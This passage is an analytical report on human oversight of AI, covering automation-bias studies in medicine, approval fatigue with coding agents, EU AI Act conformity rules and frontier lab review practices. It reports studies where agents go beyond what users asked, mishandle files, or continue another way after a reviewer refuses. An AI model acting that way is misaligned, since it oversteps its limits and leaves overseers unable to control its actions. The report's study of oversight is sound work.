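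Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors from AI errors, but it can't show whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from believing bad advice.

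In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question before seeing the AI's answer, so the study could separate the two effects. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. This is a good result for people working with AI, although the published figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 87% of a subset of 192 questions.

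The AI cited medical sources for its answers, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. In 48 cases, the physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice, so removing them wouldn't clearly help. But a reviewer who checks that a source exists and seems relevant may become more confident in a wrong answer.

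Reviewers who change their minds to agree with an AI can also introduce more errors than they correct. In an experiment with pathologists' estimates, *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* counted 67 assessments out of 560 in which experts switched to the AI's view on whether a value was above or below 25%. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these and introduced one in 38. The reported 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.

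The largest effect comes from an experiment with simulated AI, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from the simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A tool that is wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start is unusual, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to a hospital.

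One trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments with those of doctors who didn't, and found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot, but it could also mean that they paid little attention to it. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

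### Approving an agent's actions

A doctor in a trial knows that each case matters, but someone who supervises an AI agent may see dozens of harmless requests in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

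Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue wouldn't explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Still, even if people in real jobs caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers, nearly half would get through.

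In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that figure proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which is more informative. Plans are easier to judge than lines of code, and there are fewer of them. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides watching agents and reviewing finished work, they already set limits beforehand and plan the work with the agent.

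Asking people less often is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. They clearly read the requests, since 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

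In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These people saw fewer requests but blocked slightly less, 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. For 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they blocked only about 40%. Reducing the number of requests therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, at least over 18 actions, which are too few to tire many people.

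Yan's study has some weaknesses. Later participants were all put in the group with standing rules instead of being assigned at random, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the study counted as going too far. But participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, including those who blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, which includes a study of 12 people, similarly found that lapses in overseeing agents often happen without the user noticing. Reviewers' own sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have.

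Sometimes the request itself makes review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. A typical one asks for permission to run a script called "setup.py", which sounds routine but reveals nothing about what is in the script. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

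An agent may continue even after a reviewer refuses its request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the limit they had tried to set.

Supervision helps against some dangers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents (2025)* studied websites that manipulate visitors, for instance by hiding important terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But the agent's plan and actions appeared side by side, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions that happened too quickly.

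### Which conditions help

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the more promising measures, and Green cites experiments in which it improved results. But in the dermatology study, every physician answered first, and many still gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't do clearly better than the AI alone.

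Regardless of these results, deciding first also leaves a record of the reviewer's own answer, so an organisation can count the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. Without that record, the dermatologists' 110 corrections and 23 new errors would have appeared only as a rise in accuracy.

Experience seems to protect people more reliably than a short course. The senior radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the junior ones, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect. Green concludes from older research that training people specifically about automation bias can reduce it but not eliminate it.

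More time might help, but the evidence is limited. In the pathology experiment, the share of harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. *AI Consilium* describes another trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but also took longer, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

Correcting an error should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, but nothing comparable for agreeing with the algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it probably prevents some good ones too. Requiring only a short reason for either decision would make both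 take the same effort.

Seeded errors, which AESIA recommends in its forced-error mode, are clearly useful for measuring whether reviewers catch errors, and several of the experiments above depend on them. None of these experiments tested whether practising with seeded errors makes people more attentive afterwards. The mammogram study suggests including some errors from the start as a precaution, because ten correct suggestions in a row may teach reviewers to stop checking.

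### How many cases to check

An organisation that can't review everything may check a random sample. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, the sample must include about 300 decisions to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

Each case has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* cases are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. This has to be 5% or less:

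0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The organisation therefore needs 299 cases. The calculation assumes that the sample is random and small compared with the total. The energy company's team leader, who checks 25 closed complaints every Friday, would have a 22% chance of seeing an error in a given week and would need 12 weeks to check 299.

It also assumes that the reviewer recognises the error. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the chance of finding one in each case falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598. If they noticed as few as Anthropic's testers did, the sample would have to be 2,202 cases. A company that checks 299 cases and finds nothing may have a good system or inattentive reviewers, and it can't tell which unless it has tested the reviewers.

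A sample of this kind can show that a system makes mistakes, but it does little for the people affected. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% are wrong, it makes 100 errors a day. A reviewer who checks 299 of those decisions and finds three errors leaves the other 97 uncorrected.

### Working through the alerts

Software can choose the cases for review instead. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 daily cases are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 45 harmful cases and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so reviewers receive about 543 alerts, of which about one in 12 is real. At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 27 hours a day.

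Five of the 50 harmful cases never reach a reviewer. If the reviewers recognise four out of five of the other 45, they stop 36. They also learn that "dismiss" is nearly always the right answer, much as Anthropic's testers could learn that "approve" was.

A better detector helps, but it depends on what gets better.

| Detector | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 543 | 45 | 27 hours |
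| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 547 | about 50 | 27 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | about 145 | 45 | 7 hours |

Catching nearly every harmful case barely changes the reviewers' workload, but reducing false alarms cuts it to a day's work for one person. Which improvement is more valuable depends on how harmful the missed cases are.

Twenty-seven hours of work in a day also means that some alerts must wait. If alerts arrive evenly around the clock, a new one comes every two minutes and 39 seconds, but a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Even with someone always on duty, 63 alerts are waiting after 24 hours, and the newest will wait more than three hours. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, which makes the delay worse. Three hours hardly matter for a loan refusal. But the doctor had only 40 minutes in the insulin pump case, and the truck left the warehouse after 39, so even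 a correct review would come too late in either case. This is why the draft European standard's clause on reaction time matters, and why software may have to contain the harm before anyone has reviewed the alert.

### Do these findings count against human review?

Green also concludes from the evidence that if reviewers can't do what a policy expects of them, the policy makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the people who operate it.

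His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers for a poor investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers probably should have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy such an unreliable system.

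Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When people criticised the algorithm, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. An agency can use human review in this way to take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

The usual reply is that the evidence supports testing reviewers before relying on them, not removing them. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites cases where oversight worked, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, alongside many where it failed. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where they have been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

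Green largely agrees, and he rejects letting algorithms run by themselves. Under his proposal, a public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with experiments that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because even a reviewer who caught every wrong match would only make an unjust system run more smoothly.

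The reply is convincing about errors, but Walter's condition is harder to apply than it sounds. If nobody has tested the reviewers, removing them leaves the system running alone, which may also be untested. The burden of proof should apply to both arrangements. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers, but it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, so Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

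A bank could run such a test in a few weeks using several hundred old applications, including some where the payslips plainly contradict the software's recommendation. It would compare decisions made by the software alone, by officers alone, and by officers using the software. It should count serious errors separately, because an average would hide them. If officers using the software miss most of the contradictions, the bank can have them read the payslips before they see the score, give them fewer cases, or put the new salary at the top of the screen, and then retest. If nothing works, it has to improve the software or stop using it.

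## What proves that a review requirement has been met: self-assessment, standards and certification

Even if the bank's officers pass such a test, the result applies only to that bank. An organisation choosing an AI system usually has to rely on what the seller says about it. Suppose the 2028 brochure for the CV-ranking tool ends with "CE marked. Built to EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 certified." An employer might assume somebody has tested whether recruiters can oversee the tool.

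The CE marking is based on the provider's own declaration that the tool meets EU law. EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, so following it can bring a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat the requirements it covers as met unless they can show otherwise. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from an outside auditor, but the auditor examined how the company manages AI and may never have examined the tool itself.

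### The provider assesses its own product

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. For recruitment, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes "internal control", which Annex VI describes. No outside body takes part. The provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
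2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight
3. verify that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the system after sale, match that documentation

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance.

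Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures that the system needs, including those that help users interpret its outputs. The CV tool's provider might write that recruiters need to see the main reasons for each score and be able to move an applicant up the list. The provider then decides for itself whether its screen is good enough. Neither annex prescribes a trial with recruiters, so an engineer could decide this from the design alone.

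The legislators explain this choice in Recital 125 of the Act. Professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but these AI systems pose different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The provider also knows the product best and has reason to be careful, because breaching its obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

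An authority will usually look at the tool only after it has gone on sale, and perhaps only after a complaint. The employer can't easily check the provider's reasoning either, because the Act gives authorities, but not customers, a right to see the technical documentation. A large employer could ask for a contract that gives it access to the documentation's section on oversight. Without that access, an employer can learn from the CE marking who is legally responsible for the claim, but little about the evidence behind it.

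AI in products that EU safety law already regulates follows that law's procedure instead. For a medical device as risky as the insulin pump, that procedure normally involves an outside body.

### When the provider needs an outside assessor

Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. The provider of the stadium's facial recognition system may need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, depending on which standards the provider has used.

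A provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, or if it has used common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue when standards are missing or inadequate. It must go to a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied only part of a standard, and for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

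If the rules applied today, the stadium's provider would have to use a notified body, because no cited standard covers the requirements, including those on oversight and accuracy. That body would examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and could ask for more tests, so someone outside the company would look at how the software enforces the two-person check.

Once a full set of standards is available, the same provider could do without that outsider. A new standard on human oversight would then help reduce outside scrutiny in the one area where Article 14 itself requires a human check before anyone acts. Self-assessment makes sense for the software lock, which the provider can test as well as anyone. It is less suited to judging whether two guards decide independently, because a provider that wants to sell its system has little reason to look for problems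 there.

### How a presumption of conformity arises

EN 18286, the standard in the brochure, is the first to have completed the whole process for the AI Act.

1. **Request.** The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and amended the request in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, wrote the text. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
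3. **Enquiry.** National standards bodies received the draft in October 2025 to comment and vote on it. It failed the vote in January 2026.
4. **Formal vote.** The catalogue record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the date when the vote on formal approval closed.
5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
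6. **Assessment.** The Commission compared the standard with the Act and with its own request.
7. **Citation.** On 14 October 2026 the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard.

The presumption begins only with the citation. Companies could buy EN 18286 and follow every clause between July and October, but doing so had no special legal effect. On 23 July the British standards body, BSI, announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This claim was 12 weeks too early and too broad, since a standard can bring a presumption only for the provisions it covers.

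The word "harmonised" adds to the confusion because it can correctly describe a standard that has not yet been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the standard harmonised on 30 July, more than two months before its citation. The presumption lasts only as long as the citation, so a buyer who wants to know whether it applies has to check the Official Journal and may have to check again later.

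Citation also affects access to the text. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after citation. People can therefore request EN 18286, but they still have to buy the draft standard on human oversight.

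### What the Commission checks

The same reply describes how the Commission planned to review AI standards, using its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fit together.

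Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This is hard to apply to human oversight. A standard for the insulin pump could easily meet the criterion by specifying how loud an alarm must be, but whether a doctor answers the alarm in time depends largely on how many patients that doctor has, and so on the clinic's resources. The Commission evidently doesn't apply the criterion literally to every standard, because the draft of EN 18286 had clauses titled "Resources" and "Competence". Still, the oversight standard is unlikely to settle how many reviewers a provider's customer needs.

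The Commission can refuse to cite a standard. After it cites one, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission said in its reply that it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short, and that it could issue guidance in the meantime.

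### How much the presumption helps

The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. If a cited oversight standard requires the CV tool to show the reasons for each score, and the tool does so, an authority can't simply demand that the provider prove recruiters understand the ranking. It has to show that the tool fails Article 14 despite meeting the standard, for instance with a test in which most recruiters misread the reasons.

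The authority can also dispute that the provider followed the standard. This is often easier to argue, because under internal control the presumption depends on the provider's own claim that it applied the standard correctly, which nobody outside the company has checked.

Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard. A provider that has developed a better way for recruiters to check a ranking can describe it in the technical documentation and show how it meets Article 14. Making its own case costs more and is less predictable than following the standard, so most companies will probably prefer the standard, even if their own method would help recruiters more.

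### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its AI systems. Consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it also addresses human oversight. That may be true of the procedures, but complying with the standard doesn't create a presumption that a product meets Article 14.

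The last annex of CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), matches the draft's clauses to the parts of the Act they are meant to support. It lists most of Article 17, the first sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. It doesn't list Article 14 on human oversight, and another annex refers readers to a separate draft for that subject. The final list may differ, so a provider should read the published version.

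In its amended request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which don't include Article 17. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should therefore check what the October decision itself says about the standard's effect, rather than rely on summaries.

The provider of the CV tool could follow EN 18286 closely and still sell a tool that is hard to oversee. It might have a documented design process, trained engineers and a complaints procedure, but put the button for overriding a score three menus deep. The provider should eventually learn of this problem through complaints, but until then it could truthfully say that it follows the standard.

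The draft of EN 18286 sets a stricter test of effectiveness than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company count as effective by carrying out its own plan, however modest. Under the draft, the quality management system is effective when it and the AI systems it covers meet the standard's requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft also requires a review of the quality management system if the investigation of a serious incident finds it inadequate. Under the draft, the provider in the parental-leave case couldn't call its procedures effective merely because staff had followed them.

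As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited in the Official Journal for the AI Act, so providers have no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

### Publishing first and correcting later

In October 2025, the high-risk duties were still due to start in August 2026, and most of the standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures their technical boards took in response. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each draft for final comments before the enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the standard could be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would immediately start work on the next version, which would deal with comments from the enquiry.

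Normally, the committee revises the draft using the comments, and national members then vote on the revised text. Skipping the vote therefore also skips this revision, which is probably the greater loss.

For example, a hospital might point out during the enquiry on the oversight draft that the clause on reaction times assumes one alarm at a time. If most national members still approve the draft, the clause could be published unchanged. If the Commission then cites the standard, pump makers who follow the clause could have a presumption of conformity, although the committee already knew about the problem. A correction a year later would do little for pumps that hospitals had already bought.

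CEN and CENELEC call the measures temporary and argue that they have to balance speed with inclusiveness. They also say that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21 that can also comment, including trade unions and consumer groups. An imperfect standard may be better than none, because without one every provider has to interpret words such as "effective" for itself. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad clause, or it can cite the standard with a restriction.

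Reliance on a small drafting group also raises the question of who is in it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the experts' affiliations were secret. The Commission replied that it has no official statistics, but that a survey by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness found that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It also considered industry's central role reasonable because companies are the main users of the standards.

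The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The complaint came before the decision to speed up the work, so it wasn't a criticism of the drafting group, but that group's smaller size makes the secrecy harder to defend.

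The argument for the shortcut is weaker now than it was in 2025. The Digital Omnibus has moved the first high-risk duties to December 2027, which gives the committee 16 more months. The normal route can also be reasonably fast, judging by EN 18286. That standard couldn't take the shortcut, which requires a positive enquiry, because its vote failed in January. The committee apparently revised the text and held a formal vote, and the standard was still ready nine months after the enquiry draft. A mistake in the oversight standard could affect how quickly a doctor hears about an overdose, so taking a few more months to deal with the comments seems worthwhile. The committee can't use all 16 months, though, because providers need time to design their products around the final text.

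### What stands behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, for instance by specifying what auditors need to know about AI.

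Accreditation is often voluntary, and an unaccredited consultant can issue a certificate. The employer should check that the certification body's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 and not just some other standard.

The first audit has two stages. The auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then check whether it does what the documents describe. They return at least once a year for a smaller audit, and the company needs a full recertification after three years.

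If the energy company applied for a certificate, the auditor would probably start with its statement of applicability and its rule that a team leader checks 25 closed complaints every Friday. The auditor could interview the team leader and look at training records and the results of some past checks. A Friday without a record would be a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and the company would have to correct it.

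Auditors work with samples, so they can miss such failures. If the team leader skipped 5 of the year's 52 checks and the auditor picks four Fridays at random, the chance that all four have a record is

(47/52) × (46/51) × (45/50) × (44/49) ≈ 0.66.

The auditor therefore has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a missed Friday. A larger sample would raise that chance, but the auditor has just a few days and must also check the company's policy, risk assessments, suppliers and much else.

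The sample also shows whether the checks took place, which is easier to establish than whether they were done well. A rushed check that missed the oxygen machine could still leave a perfect record. An experienced auditor might notice the time stamps and ask how the company knows that its check works. The company would have a convincing answer if it had tested its team leader with seeded errors, but it could probably get its certificate without doing so, because the standard doesn't require this particular test.

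A certificate is still useful, because an outsider has confirmed that the procedures exist and that people seem to follow them, and will return next year. Such checks can expose a company that has described a review process but never put it in place. But every certificate has a scope, and the CV tool's maker might have certified only the department that develops its payroll software. The employer should therefore read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, which may show that the maker excluded a control on human review.

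### Why the certificate brings no presumption

ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Official Journal cited it for that purpose, and the Commission has already rejected it as a way to meet Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says that the standard and the Act differ in their overall objective and in how they understand "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty. That effect can be good or bad, and a company may judge it partly by its own goals. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An energy company might treat slow complaint handling as a serious risk to its costs, but the Act addresses harm to the customer who loses power.

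The standards also differ in content. BSI (2026) compared them in a webinar on 21 July and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that meets Article 17's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Some of the standard's other controls are optional, unlike the Act's requirements. BSI's group sells certification and benefits if companies need a second standard, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's conclusion.

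Certification to EN 18286 wouldn't extend the presumption either, because the presumption comes from following the cited standard, with or without a certificate. An auditor's report could still be useful evidence if an authority doubts that the provider followed the standard.

The table sets out what the employer can infer from the brochure's claims and from a few similar ones.

| Claim | Who makes it | What was checked | Legal effect under the AI Act |
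|---|---|---|---|
| "CE marked", after internal control | The provider | The provider's own procedures and technical documentation, including its oversight measures | Necessary for sale; the provider is responsible, and an authority can dispute the claim |
| "Assessed by a notified body" | The notified body, in a certificate | The provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation | Necessary for some biometric systems; the provider remains responsible |
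| "Built to EN 18286" | The provider | The provider's quality procedures, possibly only by the provider itself | A presumption for the provisions that the citation covers, but none for Article 14 |
| "Built to prEN 18229-3" | The provider | Whatever the provider chose to check against a draft on human oversight | None while the standard is a draft, or after publication until the Official Journal cites it |
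| "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | A sample of the organisation's processes within the certificate's scope | No presumption, though a contract may require the certificate |
| "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" | The company | Possibly nothing | None |

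## Internal review practice and official interpretation

The brochure for the CV-ranking tool might also describe one of the provider's own internal rules, such as "An engineer who did not write the update tests every new version and can block its release." No law requires this particular check, and no auditor has looked at it. An employer comparing two suppliers would still want to know how far it can rely on that statement.

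The rule has some practical value. If a sales manager wants an update released late on a Friday, everyone knows who decides. The rule also produces records, so if an authority investigates the discrimination against women who took parental leave, the provider can show the form on which the engineer compared men's and women's scores. The form can also hurt the provider if the engineer left the box for that comparison empty, because the company then knew what to check and didn't check it. The test results can also go into the technical documentation that the provider examines in its own conformity assessment under Annex VI.

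The rule doesn't create a presumption of conformity, however carefully the engineer works. It isn't a certificate either, because the company would be certifying itself. An authority can also disagree with the provider's view that its checks make human oversight "effective" within the meaning of Article 14.

### OpenAI's review before staff use and release

The largest AI developers have much more elaborate rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review works like an approval gate, but it applies to a whole model instead of a single action.

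Internal reviewers don't necessarily make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since revised, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards. OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject its recommendations, even when the group had identified a real danger, and a committee of the board oversaw these decisions.

The board committee is more powerful. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice. This is better evidence than most companies can offer that a reviewer's objection has an effect. But it came out in a lawsuit, and two requests don't show how many models the committee should have delayed.

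OpenAI can also change its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company considered its original framework, mostly from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That is a good reason to rewrite it, since reviewers using a process designed for older models would ask the wrong questions. But a company can also rewrite a rule because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell which reason led to the change.

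The people who carry out the reviews can also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. A customer who relied on the team's work can't easily check which account is correct.

Some of the practices OpenAI has published are still goals. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change. A buyer who quotes the guidelines as a description of current practice would be overstating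 them.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

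METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if METR is independent.

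*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the standards for accountants who audit a company. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

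The point about authority is correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The point about independence is harder to judge. METR doesn't accept payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, which addresses financial ties but not friendships. Still, Gyges' conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check seems too strong. An evaluator that can't stop a model can still publish a finding the company would have preferred to keep quiet, and people would notice if the company then ended its access.

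OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. METR works with both companies, so customers hoping that two separate groups of evaluators will catch each other's mistakes have less protection than the number of organisations suggests.

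### The White House accord

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with either independent external auditors or evaluators.

The choice between an auditor and an evaluator matters for internal review. An auditor could check whether staff follow the company's own review rule, while an evaluator might test a model for dangers without looking at the company's reviews. A company could apparently keep the pledge by using such an evaluator, and nobody outside the company would know whether its reviewers can overrule anyone.

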